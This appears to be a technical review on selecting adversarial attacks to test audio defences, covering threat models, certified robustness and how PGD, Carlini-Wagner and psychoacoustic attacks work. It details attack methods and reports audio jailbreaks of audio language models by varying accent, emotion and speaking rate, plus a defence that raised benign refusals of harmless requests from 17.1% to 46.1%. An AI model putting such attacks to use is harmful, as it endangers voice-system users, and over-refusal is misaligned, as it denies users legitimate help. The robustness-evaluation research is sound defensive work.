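# Choosing an Audio Adversarial Attack to Test a Defence

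## What does surviving an attack show about an audio defence?

An audio adversarial example is a recording altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or attacker-chosen output. The change is often too slight for a human listener to notice. Speech recognisers, voice-authentication systems, wake-word detectors and chatbots with spoken input are all open to such attacks, and researchers have proposed many defences. To test a defence, they attack it with an algorithm that searches for harmful alterations to a set of recordings, and count how often the defended system still behaves correctly. This count depends on the quality of both the defence and the search, so a defence can easily seem good because the search was poor.

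The best-known early demonstration is *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a neural network that turns speech into text. Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from a public test set and picked ten wrong transcripts at random for each. For every pair, they computed a faint noise that, when added to the recording, made DeepSpeech output the chosen transcript. Their algorithm minimised the size of the noise and the distance from the chosen transcript together. Every attempt succeeded, with the output matching the chosen transcript letter for letter. On average, the noise peaked 31 decibels below the recording, roughly the difference between the background sound of a quiet room and a person talking. The same method could also make DeepSpeech transcribe clips of classical music as sentences, or output nothing for a recording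 of speech.

Carlini and Wagner's result was limited in that they had full access to the network and their recordings stopped working when played through a loudspeaker to a microphone. They also said that, to their knowledge, researchers had tested all existing defences only on images. There are now many more defences for audio, but much of the reasoning about how to test them still comes from image recognition.

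### Four kinds of system, and what counts as success

A targeted attack makes a speech recogniser output one chosen transcript, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong one. Carlini and Wagner thought untargeted attacks on speech mostly uninteresting, since a misspelt word does little for an attacker. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, take them more seriously, as a denial of service in which the attacker wants a transcript too garbled to use.

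The usual measure of garbling is the word error rate, which is the number of word substitutions, insertions and deletions that separate the output from the correct transcript, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose a person says "turn off the kitchen light" and the system writes "please turn on the light". The system has inserted "please", substituted "on" for "off" and deleted "kitchen", so it has made three errors against five reference words, a rate of 60%. The rate can pass 100%. If "call home" comes out as "cancel all the alarms", two substitutions and two insertions against two reference words give 200%. Olivier and Raj cap the figure at 100%, so their averages are not directly comparable with uncapped ones. The word error rate also doesn't account for meaning. Substituting "on" for "off" in the first example would alone give a rate of only 20%, yet it reverses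 the command. For targeted attacks, testers therefore look at the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets what they wanted.

Speaker recognition covers two tasks. Identification picks the speaker out of a list of enrolled people, and verification decides whether a voice belongs to the claimed speaker. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), an overview of attacks on voice systems, explains that these systems process sound much as speech recognisers do but lack the final decoding stage that produces text. An attacker succeeds when the system names the wrong person or accepts an impostor. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) distinguishes adversarial attacks, which manipulate the input signal to exploit the model's decision boundary, from spoofing, in which the impostor typically plays back or synthesises the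 victim's voice.

Command classifiers are the simplest case. They sort a short clip into one of a few classes, such as "yes", "stop" or "unknown", and the attacker tries to make them output either any wrong class or a specific one.

Audio language models take in sound and answer in text or speech, and attackers often try to make them answer requests they ought to refuse. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of harmful requests that draw an unsafe answer, as judged by another language model. Across ten open models, 7.1% of harmful requests succeeded when a synthetic voice read them out unaltered. The share rose to 45.8% when the attacker could try many variations of language, accent, emotion and speaking rate and needed only one to work. A change of accent is audible, so this attack does not depend on keeping the alteration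 small. An attack success rate on these models is hard to interpret without the rate for plain requests, which here was 7.1%. A defensive instruction to the models cut the average attack success rate from 24.5% to 6.4%, but the benign refusal rate, the share of harmless requests turned down, rose from 17.1% to 46.1%.

### Defences and threat models

Most defences belong to one of five families.

- Some alter the input before the model receives it; *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, mentions compression, quantisation, smoothing and downsampling.
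- Purification passes the recording through a generative model, for instance a diffusion model, which rebuilds a cleaner version of it.
- Detectors try to flag manipulated recordings, for example by checking whether the transcript of one segment agrees with the transcript of the whole.
- Adversarial training puts adversarial examples into the training data, with the risk that the model learns to resist only the kind of attack it has met, as Korzh, Karimov and colleagues warn in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*.
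- Randomised smoothing runs the model on many copies of the recording, each with fresh random noise, and combines the answers.

No defence holds against an attacker who is allowed to do anything, since they could replace the whole recording instead of adding subtle noise. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide written mainly with image classifiers in mind, that without a threat model a defence is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute.

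The attacker's goal may be targeted or untargeted. A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters and its gradients, which show how each small change to the input would change the model's error. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs, or nothing. Carlini and colleagues insist that even a black-box attacker should know how the defence works, following an old principle from cryptography that a system must stay secure when only its keys are secret. Random numbers that the defence draws anew for each input can count as such a key.

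What the attacker can do usually comes down to a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). If x is the original waveform and δ the perturbation, the altered recording is x + δ, and the threat model demands that the size of δ stay at or below ε. One common version limits the largest change to any single sample of the waveform. Another fixes the signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖) decibels,

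where ‖x‖ is the square root of the summed squares of all samples. A perturbation with a tenth of the recording's magnitude gives 20 dB and one with a hundredth gives 40 dB, so higher means quieter. Olivier and Raj reckon that people would typically struggle to hear a perturbation above 20 to 25 dB.

### Why a failed attack gives only an upper bound

For a fixed budget, a system's true robust accuracy on a set of recordings is the share it handles correctly under every perturbation within that budget. A single perturbation that causes an error is enough to exclude a recording from this share. True robust accuracy therefore measures the worst case, unlike ordinary test accuracy, which can be estimated by averaging over samples.

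Computing the worst case is infeasible for almost any practical system. One second of audio at the common rate of 16,000 samples per second has 16,000 values, each of which can move up or down by as much as ε, and nobody can try all the combinations. An attack searches a tiny part of this space, usually guided by gradients. If it finds a perturbation that works, the recording is not robust. If it finds none, either no such perturbation exists or the search missed it. The tester cannot tell which, and counts the recording as a survivor either way. The measured robust accuracy therefore includes all the truly robust recordings plus an unknown number for which the search missed a working perturbation, so it is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

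Suppose a tester attacks 100 recordings that the defended system already handles correctly. The first attack breaks 30 of them, so true robust accuracy is at most 70%. The second breaks only 25, but 15 of these had survived the first. Together the attacks have broken 45 recordings, which lowers the bound to 55%, even though the second attack broke fewer than the first. A third attack can lower the bound further but cannot raise it. For this reason, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends scoring each input by the attack that did best on it.

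The word error rate under attack is a lower bound on the worst possible word error rate. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget and looks for the quietest noise that works. The noise level it reaches is an upper bound on the minimum needed, because a quieter perturbation may also succeed.

In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, a control experiment by Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) shows how loose such a bound can be. They ran the speech recogniser Whisper, without any defence, on 1,000 recordings scaled to a peak amplitude of 1. They tested two conditions with the same limit on the change to any sample. In one, they added random noise. In the other, they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the recording step by step along the gradient and pulls it back within the limit.

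| Largest change to any sample | Word error rate, random noise | Word error rate, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| none (clean recordings) | 5.25% | 5.25% |
| 0.001 | 5.21% | 38.46% |
| 0.02 | 6.14% | 95.52% |

Random noise is a very weak attack. A tester who used nothing else would have reported that Whisper withstands perturbations of this size. In an extreme example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails on one random draw in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing that failure, but an attacker who searches deliberately may find it directly.

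Some published defences have survived attacks only because the attacks failed to find adversarial examples that existed. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue et al., 2018) re-tested several image defences with stronger searches. PixelDefend, which cleans up an image with a generative model much as purification does with sound, had kept 75% accuracy in earlier evaluations but fell below 10%. A denoising defence fell from 75% to zero. The paper calls the difference between a model's true risk and its measured risk the model's "obscurity" to a given attack. Some defences do little more than increase this obscurity, by making the gradients useless to the attacker while leaving the harmful perturbations in place. This is known as gradient masking.

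A failed attack is still evidence for a defence, but its weight depends on how likely that attack was to succeed had the defence been weak. An attack's fame is not a reliable measure of this. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) points out that an attack's strength is relative to the defence it faces, because different defences hinder different attacks. A method that defeats every undefended recogniser may fail against a defence that happens to block its gradients. Testers therefore need adaptive attacks, which they design with knowledge of the defence. Even after a good adaptive attack fails, the evidence supports only the claim that these attacks, on these recordings and within this budget, found no failures beyond those reported. A later attack that succeeds only with a larger budget does not refute that claim, though it may well show that the original budget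 was too small to matter in practice.

### How a certified guarantee differs

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation below a certain size changes the system's output for a given recording, including perturbations from attacks that nobody has invented yet. The share of recordings that the system gets right with a certificate at a given size is a lower bound on true robust accuracy at that size, whereas testing with an attack gives an upper bound.

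Randomised smoothing is the most widely used route to certificates for audio. Take a command classifier, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the clip, and record the class; repeat this thousands of times and let the majority decide. If the winning class has a probability of at least p under the noise, with p above one half, then the majority cannot change for any perturbation with ‖δ‖ below

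R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The intuition is that a small shift of the clip barely changes the cloud of noisy copies around it, so a clear majority stays a majority. Since p comes from a finite number of trials, the guarantee also carries a small chance of error.

Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, applied this to twelve spoken-command classes, with 10,000 noisy copies per clip and a 0.1% chance of error. At σ = 0.02, about 92% of clips received the correct label and a certificate with a nonzero radius. The median radius was 0.064, the largest possible with 10,000 copies, so all the copies of a typical clip received the same label. When all copies agree, p is at least 0.9993, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 3.2, and the radius is 0.02 × 3.2 = 0.064. Even so, the median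 certified perturbation is 66 dB below the signal, or about one two-thousandth of its magnitude. The noise in the 2018 attack was 31 dB below the signal, by a slightly different measure. More smoothing noise would increase the radius, provided the classifier could still recognise the words.

Certificates also hold only for the smoothed system with its voting, not for the underlying model, and only for the recordings tested. They require outputs that can be put to a vote. Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy copies of one sentence typically produced 100 different transcripts, so no transcript had a majority. For speech recognition, they proved the weaker result that if the word error rate stays under some threshold with probability above one half, then after any small enough perturbation it still stays under that threshold more often than not. Checking the condition takes thousands of runs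 per recording, and they regarded that as an open problem for large models. Korzh and colleagues obtained certificates for speaker identification, but their method does not extend to speaker verification.

An attack gives an upper bound on a defence's robustness and a certificate gives a lower bound, and the two can be far apart. In *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) defended a voice agent that listens and speaks at the same time. They measured perturbations relative to the level at which the speech would mask them, so 0 dB is the edge of audibility. At 0 dB, their white-box attack forced a chosen reply in 91.7% of trials on the undefended agent and 8.3% on the defended one. Their certificate covers perturbations only up to about −26 dB, and it applies to a version of the agent that votes over 1,000 noisy runs. The version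 they would deploy doesn't vote and has no certificate. Only the attack supports the 8.3% figure for that version, and a better attack could raise it.

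## By which criteria is an attack chosen?

Researchers often describe the attack they ran against a defence as "state of the art". Some mean the newest published attack, some mean the one that does the most damage to undefended systems, and some mean the one that does the most damage to the defence being tested. A test measures a defence only if the attack is strong against that defence, and such an attack need not be the newest or the strongest against other systems.

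*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares five published attacks with a new one. Each attack was computed on the small version of the speech recogniser Whisper, and the same altered recordings were then fed to defended versions of it. Two of the attacks, MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM, are variants of PGD that steady the direction of the steps. SlothSpeech is a denial-of-service attack, and Muting Whisper puts the same sound at the start of every recording so that the recogniser outputs no text. The new attack alters the features that another neural network uses to represent the speech, then turns them back into sound. The table gives word error rates in per cent.

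| Attack | Undefended Whisper | Adversarial training | Preprocessing (PVP Vote) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (clean recordings) | 4.75 | 5.72 | 4.80 |
| PGD (2018) | 61.06 | 8.69 | 45.62 |
| MI-FGSM (2018) | 77.65 | 16.20 | 76.11 |
| VMI-FGSM (2021) | 78.84 | 30.29 | 78.34 |
| SlothSpeech (2023) | 39.50 | 9.38 | 28.47 |
| Muting Whisper (2024) | 99.52 | 6.11 | 79.52 |
| feature attack (2026) | 75.43 | 71.26 | 78.60 |

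Muting Whisper was by far the strongest attack on undefended Whisper, but against adversarial training it raised the word error rate by less than half a percentage point. A tester who chose an attack by its results on undefended Whisper would therefore have judged adversarial training almost perfect. The new attack ranked fourth on undefended Whisper but first against adversarial training. Against PVP Vote, Muting Whisper was again the strongest.

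Even the 71% does not measure how badly the adversarially trained model can fail. Liao and colleagues modelled an attacker with no access to the defended systems, so they computed every perturbation on undefended Whisper and chose the settings that did the most damage there. An attacker who had the adversarially trained model could run PGD on it directly, and the 8.69% does not measure how well that would work. They also claim a lead of 36.2 points over the "SOTA baseline" when the defence is adversarial training, but this is the average gap to VMI-FGSM, an attack designed for image classifiers.

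In audio language models, too, the defence changes which attacks matter. Feng and colleagues found that one defence cut the success rate of a wording-based attack from 17.6% to 0.4%, but did much less against attacks that vary the sound. Another defence cut the success rate of the strongest sound-based attack by almost four fifths.

### Seven criteria and their conflicts

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* that a viable attack must have a high success rate, make a change that people hardly notice, and take little computation and time. Someone testing a defence needs more criteria than these three.

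- Fit with the threat model: the attack stays within what the defender's claim allows.
- Success at a fixed budget: of two attacks under the same limit, the one that causes more failures is the better test.
- Audibility: how much of the alteration a listener notices, which the budget captures only roughly.
- Optimisation through the defence: whether the tester can compute the attack on the whole defended system, and not only on the model behind the defence.
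- Transfer: whether an adversarial example made on one model works on another.
- Cost: computing time, or queries to a commercial service.
- Working public code: whether other people can run the same attack and check it.

The threat model determines which attacks are admissible. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used only targeted attacks, since an impostor needs the system to accept them as one particular person. A stronger attack may fall outside what a defence claims to resist. The feature attack on Whisper rebuilds the entire waveform without limiting the change to each sample, so its success does not refute a claim about perturbations below such a limit. Its success does suggest that the claim covers less than a user would want.

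A quieter attack can be an easier test for a defence. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) proposes a defence for image and speech classifiers that attacks a suspicious input again until the classifier changes its answer. The new answer is often the original, correct one. This works well when the first attack used the smallest perturbation it could find, because the input then lies just across the boundary between two classes and a slight change sends it back. The paper reports more difficulty with examples farther from the boundary. An attack that minimises its perturbation, such as Carlini-Wagner, is therefore probably a poor choice for testing this defence, and an attack that uses its whole perturbation budget is probably better.

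A quieter attack can also take more computation to produce. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) presents an attack that works through a loudspeaker and a microphone. Measures to make it less perceptible drastically increased the computation, though they also tended, unexpectedly, to make the attack more robust.

The need to limit computation conflicts most directly with the need to optimise an attack through the defence. Prescott and colleagues tested neural audio codecs, which compress speech into discrete codes and rebuild it, as a defence for speech recognisers. They ran ordinary PGD, which ignores the codec, on 1,000 recordings. For two attacks optimised through the codec, they had enough computing power for only 500 recordings, and they ran one of these attacks at three noise limits instead of five. *Precision-Varying Prediction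 (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that varies the numerical precision of the recogniser's arithmetic. Its attacks covered 100 English and 100 German recordings, with 4,000 optimisation steps each. An attack that needs more computation thus gives a more relevant error rate, but from a smaller sample and so with a wider margin of error.

Transfer depends heavily on how closely the target model is related to the model used to make the adversarial examples. *Selective Masking Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2025) tested distantly related models. It reports that examples made on one recogniser worked on Whisper in 51.58% of cases and on Microsoft's Azure service in 48.24%, and that earlier audio attacks mostly failed to transfer. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) studied public recognisers and the private versions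 that organisations fine-tune from them. Perturbations computed on the public model raised the average word error rate of the fine-tuned versions from 16.4% to 92.6%.

Nafez and colleagues also compared eight attacks at a fixed budget, set by a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 dB. They computed the attacks on public models and ran them against fine-tuned versions protected by their own defence, in two languages and on three recognisers. On Whisper in Polish, the word error rate ranged from 22.5% under PGD with 1,000 steps to 26.0% under a 50-step variant that randomly transforms the sound at each step. In Portuguese, the 1,000-step PGD was the strongest, at 25.3%. The attack they used for their main results was not the strongest in any of the six comparisons, and on Whisper in Portuguese it reached 21.7%. The differences are small, but in every case using the weaker attack makes the defence look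 slightly better than it is.

Public code saves the tester work and lets others repeat the test. *NCCR* (2025), on detecting adversarial examples, takes its attacks on speaker recognition from the SpeakerGuard platform. Bai and colleagues tested their purification defence with torchattacks, a general library, and the published code of FAKEBOB, a black-box attack on speaker recognition. Such code usually targets an ordinary, undefended model, and the tester must rewrite parts of it for a new defence or task. For example, Nafez and colleagues adapted AutoAttack, a widely used bundle of four attacks on image classifiers, to speech. They dropped two of the attacks, which rely on class scores or class boundaries that a transcript does not have.

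### Twenty attacks screened for a CAPTCHA

The most explicit published selection was made for an unusual purpose, creating audio CAPTCHAs. *Attacks as Defenses* (Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2023) reviewed 20 attacks on speech recognisers for this use. An audio CAPTCHA is a recording of letters, digits or words that a website visitor must type in to prove they are human. Automated programs get past it by using a speech recogniser, so the website would benefit from an adversarial example that people understand but recognisers transcribe wrongly.

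The researchers set four requirements. People must be able to understand the audio. The recogniser should output nothing, because a program can often repair a wrong transcript. For example, it can guess that "too" stands for "two" because they sound alike, and if the recogniser always writes "crown" for "two", it can find the pattern with simple statistics. The audio must transfer between recognisers, since the website cannot know which one the solver uses. The owner of a commercial recogniser should also be able to tell when someone is feeding it CAPTCHAs. The audio had to meet these requirements even if the solver knew exactly how the website made it, and the researchers regarded a CAPTCHA as broken if the solver got just 1% of them right.

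The researchers ruled out nine of the 20 attacks. Five produce signals that people cannot hear, which is useless when a person has to type what they heard, and two produce audio that people hear as noise. Another two work without gradients and, in the researchers' judgement, give poorer sound. Ten of the remaining eleven work by optimisation. Of these, the researchers kept Carlini-Wagner and P-PGD, a variant of PGD, because both have high success rates and work on recognisers of any architecture, whereas the others can fail after minor changes to the recogniser. They also kept the eleventh, the Kenansville attack, which deletes the faintest frequency components of a recording. They chose these three by argument and ran experiments only on them.

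The first experiment measured transfer. The researchers altered 1,000 recordings with each attack, using the open recogniser DeepSpeech, and sent the results to recognisers from Google, IBM and Wit.ai. They measured the distance between each transcript and the correct one by counting insertions, deletions and substitutions of speech sounds. On Google's recogniser, the distance was 13.64 for P-PGD, 49.31 for Kenansville and only 2.56 for Carlini-Wagner, whose transcripts still sounded much like the original words. The order was the same on IBM's recogniser, with 24.5 for P-PGD, 49.76 for Kenansville and 5.94 for Carlini-Wagner. On Wit.ai's, Carlini-Wagner scored higher than P-PGD, with 23.76 against 19.82, but Kenansville was still by far the highest at 48.39. The researchers dropped Carlini-Wagner and P-PGD, the two optimisation attacks.

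Kenansville still had to be tested against a solver who knows how it works. Natural recordings have no completely empty frequencies, so Abdullah and colleagues suspected that the deleted components confused the recognisers and that a little white noise would fill the gaps. They altered about 560 clips of letters, digits and words, then made 230 noisy copies of each, with five random draws at each of 46 noise levels. The attack counted as successful only if the recogniser returned nothing for any of the copies. They set the limit of intelligibility at the average distortion caused by GSM, the sound compression used in older mobile phone calls.

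Within that limit, and without added noise, Kenansville had made Google's recogniser fail on more than 90% of clips. With the noise, the recogniser got about half of them right. Results for the other recognisers were similar, except for Wit.ai. Requiring all 230 copies to fail favours the solver, who in practice would have to pick out the right transcript from many, but the researchers had assumed a solver with unlimited guesses. They also concede that their distortion measure is a poor guide to what people can understand. Even so, half is far above the 1% they had allowed, and they went on to design their own attack.

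The steps of this selection also suit testing a defence quite well. The tester writes down the requirements, discards the attacks that cannot meet them, runs the rest, and lets the opponent respond. But not all the requirements apply. A CAPTCHA needs transfer, but in a white-box test the tester can compute the attack on the defended model itself, so a poor transfer score is no reason to drop Carlini-Wagner. That attack succeeded every time on DeepSpeech, to which its inventors had full access. Transfer does matter when the claim concerns an attacker without access, as with the fine-tuned recognisers.

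CAPTCHAs and hidden attacks also have different requirements. A CAPTCHA may be unpleasant to listen to as long as people get the letters right, but signals they cannot hear are worthless in it. The website's operator wants recognisers to detect the recordings, and an empty transcript is ideal. A hidden attack must not arouse suspicion, so signals that people cannot hear are a serious threat to a voice assistant. The attacker may want the transcript to contain a particular command, and someone attacking a detector wants to avoid detection.

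Both kinds of test should include the response of a knowledgeable opponent, who is the defender when an attack is being tested and the attacker when a defence is. If a defence adds noise to its input, a tester who ran Kenansville unchanged might conclude that the defence works. But an attacker who knew about the noise would delete more of the recording to compensate, which would lower the sound quality. The tester needs to know whether that would succeed within the budget.

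### Which attacks recent defence papers used

Recent evaluations use between one and about ten attacks. *MDD* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector for speaker verification with PGD alone. *AEGIS* (2026) tested a defence of audio language models with recordings from three existing collections of jailbreaks, inputs designed to draw out answers a model should refuse. The table gives publication years, but PGD had circulated since 2017 and FAKEBOB since 2019.

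| Defence paper | System defended | Attacks used, with their years |
|---|---|---|
| *NCCR*, 2025 | speaker recognition | PGD (2018), Carlini-Wagner in its image version (2017), FAKEBOB (2021) |
| Bai and colleagues, 2025 | speaker verification | PGD (2018) |
| Prescott and colleagues, 2026 | speech recognition | PGD (2018), BPDA with EOT (2018), SoftVQ-PGD (2026) |
| Pizarro and colleagues, 2026 | speech recognition | Carlini-Wagner for speech (2018), psychoacoustic attack (2018–2019), Carlini-Wagner adapted to the defence (2026) |
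| Bai and colleagues, 2026 | speaker verification | PGD (2018) and MI-FGSM (2018), each also adapted to the defence; FAKEBOB (2021) |
| *AEGIS*, 2026 | audio language models | AJailBench, JALM-Bench and SACRED-Bench (all 2025) |
| Nafez and colleagues, 2026 | speech recognition | PGD (2018), Carlini-Wagner (2017), AutoAttack (2020), M-DI² (2019), ILAP (2019), SAGO (2024), MI-CWA (2024), two PGD variants of their own (2026) |

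Every row except those for audio language models includes PGD or Carlini-Wagner. Many newer attacks exist, but these two remain useful because they are general search methods, which look for a perturbation that improves whatever objective the tester writes down. SoftVQ-PGD, from 2026, takes the same steps as PGD and differs only in how it computes the gradient through the codec. The adapted attack of Pizarro and colleagues is Carlini-Wagner with its objective averaged over three numerical precisions. Both attacks add knowledge of the defence to a search method that is eight years old.

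Results from Nafez and colleagues suggest that knowing the defence can matter far more than the choice of algorithm. On Whisper in Polish, their eight attacks differed by at most 3.5 points. They then considered an attacker who trains a substitute model with the same defence, on other data, and computes the perturbations on that model. With the search algorithm unchanged, the word error rate rose from 24.2% to 44.1%. MI-CWA, a newer algorithm that combined six such substitutes and needed about twelve times the computation, raised it only a little further, to 46.4%. A tester with limited time would have gained much more here from adapting the old attack than from trying a new one, though this is one defence in one setting and the balance may differ elsewhere.

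Old attacks also have the advantage of wide use, so testers know which settings work and can compare results across papers. If a new attack fails, the cause might be a bug or an unlucky setting rather than the strength of the defence, and it is hard to tell which when few others have run the algorithm.

The older algorithms look weakest when attacks must transfer between models. In the Whisper comparison, when attacks were transferred from the undefended model to the adversarially trained one, VMI-FGSM produced more than three times the error rate of PGD. Plain PGD is therefore not enough to test a claim about attackers who lack access to the defended model.

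Another problem is that defenders can train on the attack they later use as a test. Bai and colleagues trained their 2026 purifier on PGD examples made against a particular speaker-verification network, and one of their tests ran the same kind of PGD against the same network. Their results with FAKEBOB, which works differently, are better evidence that the purifier can handle attacks it was not trained on.

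Running an attack without adapting it to the defence is a more serious fault than using an old attack, which matters little in itself. In the 2025 evaluation of the speaker-verification detector, PGD targeted only the verification system, not the detector, so we don't know how the detector would fare against someone trying to evade it. Fixed collections of recordings have the same limitation, however new they are. The evaluation of *AEGIS* keeps one whole jailbreak collection out of training and tests on it, so the defence faces unfamiliar recordings, but they were made before the defence existed and could not have been adapted to it.

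## How do the gradient-based attacks on speech recognition work, and which is strongest?

PGD, Carlini-Wagner and the psychoacoustic attacks all reuse the method that trains a speech recogniser. In training, an algorithm measures how far the network's output is from the correct transcript, works out how a small change to each parameter would alter that error, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the recording. The attacks differ in the quantity they try to raise or lower and in how they keep the alteration small. None of them is the strongest on every recogniser, and which of two common kinds of network is more vulnerable can depend on the attack used.

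### PGD looks for any error

The loss, L(f(x + δ), y), measures the recogniser's error, where f is the recogniser, x the recording, δ the perturbation and y the correct transcript. Some recognisers output a sentence piece by piece, and their loss is low when they give each correct piece a high probability. Others, such as DeepSpeech, give a probability to every character in each short slice of sound, with 50 slices per second. The decoder then merges repeated characters and drops blanks, so "a, a, b, blank, blank, b" becomes "abb". Because many sequences of characters and blanks produce the same text, these recognisers use the CTC (connectionist temporal classification) loss, which adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that produce the correct text and takes the negative logarithm.

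Untargeted PGD looks for the perturbation within the budget that makes the loss as large as possible:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

If the budget limits the change to each sample of the waveform, every step of the search is

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε).

The gradient ∇L shows whether raising or lowering each sample would increase the loss. Taking only its sign moves every sample by the same amount α, and clipping brings any sample that has passed the limit back to it. If the budget is a signal-to-noise ratio, the attack instead moves a distance α along the gradient and, if δ is then longer than ε = ‖x‖ / 10^(SNR/20), shrinks it to that length. At 25 dB, ε is about 5.6% of the recording's magnitude.

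The number and size of the steps affect the result. With α at a tenth of ε, the change to an audio sample needs ten steps to grow from zero to the limit, and any further steps let it reverse when the gradient changes. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, a study of Whisper, Olivier and Raj (2022) used this step size and 200 steps. Attacking a typical sentence took about two minutes on the medium-sized model.

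PGD tests whether a defence fails at all, using little compute. A high word error rate under PGD disproves a claim that transcripts stay accurate within the budget, but it does not show that an attacker could choose the words. The loss is also only a stand-in for the word error rate. It can rise when the recogniser's confidence drops on words it still gets right, so PGD may use part of its budget on changes that cause no errors.

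### Carlini-Wagner forces a chosen transcript

The Carlini-Wagner attack replaces the correct transcript with a target t and lowers the loss instead of raising it:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · L(f(x + δ), t) subject to the peak level of δ staying below τ.

The constant c sets how much reaching the target matters compared with keeping the noise small. Carlini and Wagner wanted the lowest possible peak, but minimising the peak directly made the search oscillate around a solution without settling, so they minimised the sum of squares and capped the peak with a separate limit, τ. This limit starts high, and the attacker lowers it each time the recogniser outputs the target, until the search finds no further solution.

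A later version of the attack, described by Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, started with a limit of 2,000 on a scale where the loudest possible sample is about 32,768. They checked the transcript every ten steps and multiplied the limit by 0.8 whenever the transcript matched the target. After three successes, the limit was at most 1,024.

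Carlini and Wagner's attack takes far more computation than PGD. They allowed up to 5,000 steps, and one example took about an hour on one graphics card, or a few minutes per example when they computed ten at once. The noise had to be about 0.1 dB louder for each extra character in the target transcription.

Carlini and Wagner also found that the choice of loss matters. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX", the CTC loss still falls when the "A" is made more like an "A", although only the last letter needs to change. They switched to a loss that leaves out a character once it is more likely than any other, and gave each character its own constant c. This lowered the average noise from 31 dB to 38 dB below the recording. However, the quieter examples worked reliably only on a recogniser that takes the most likely character in every slice. Against a decoder that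 compares many candidate sentences, the output often came close to the target without matching it. A tester should therefore check the attack on the decoder that the defended system uses.

The Carlini-Wagner attack is suited to testing whether a defence stops attackers from making a recogniser output a chosen command, such as one telling a voice assistant to open a door. If the attack fails, that is weaker evidence that the defence is robust in general, because the recogniser can still output nonsense instead of the attacker's sentence. Testers who use this attack should also report the word error rate against the correct transcript.

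### Psychoacoustic attacks hide the sound

PGD and Carlini-Wagner measure the size of a perturbation regardless of how audible it is. A loud tone makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. This effect is called masking, and MP3 compression uses it to discard sounds that listeners wouldn't hear. A psychoacoustic attack puts its perturbation where the recording masks it.

To do so, it needs a masking threshold, the level below which an added sound should be inaudible at each moment and frequency. Qin and colleagues cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, about an eighth of a second, and compute the level at each frequency. They then pick out the maskers, which are peaks loud enough to hear by themselves and stronger than anything else within half a Bark on either side. The Bark is a unit of frequency matched to human hearing, which spans about 24 of them. Each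 masker raises the threshold around it, and the final threshold is the sum of these contributions and the quietest level people can hear in silence.

By these formulas, a 60 dB masker at 1,000 Hz hides sounds up to about 52 dB at its own frequency. It hides sounds up to 32 dB one Bark higher, at about 1,165 Hz, but only up to 25 dB one Bark lower, at about 850 Hz. An attacker can therefore add fairly strong noise just above a loud tone's frequency, but much less below it.

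Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, applied the threshold to the gradient. They attacked Kaldi, a recogniser that uses a neural network to score speech sounds and then searches for the likeliest sequence of words. At each step, they computed how much room remained between the perturbation and the threshold, added a tolerance λ in decibels, and converted the result into a factor between 0 and 1. Multiplying the gradient by this factor stops the perturbation from growing where there is no room. They also used forced alignment to find the timing at which the target sentence best fits the original sound.

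Hiding the perturbation made the attack harder. After 500 steps without the threshold, the word error rate against the target sentence was 1.43%, so the attack nearly always worked. With the threshold and a tolerance of 20 dB, the error rate rose to 64.29%, and forced alignment reduced it to 36.43%. More steps and a looser tolerance helped. When Schönherr and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 steps, stopped at the first success and avoided targets too long for the recording, 98 of 100 attacks on speech succeeded with a tolerance of 40 dB.

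Qin and colleagues penalised perturbations above the threshold. They found it too hard to start with a large perturbation and push it below the threshold while also fooling the recogniser, so they split the search into two stages.

1. For 1,000 steps, the attack looks for a small perturbation that produces the target, using the shrinking limit described above and ignoring the threshold.
2. For another 4,000 steps, it drops the limit and minimises L(f(x + δ), t) + α · P, where P is the average number of decibels by which the perturbation exceeds the threshold. Frequencies where it stays below the threshold add nothing to P.

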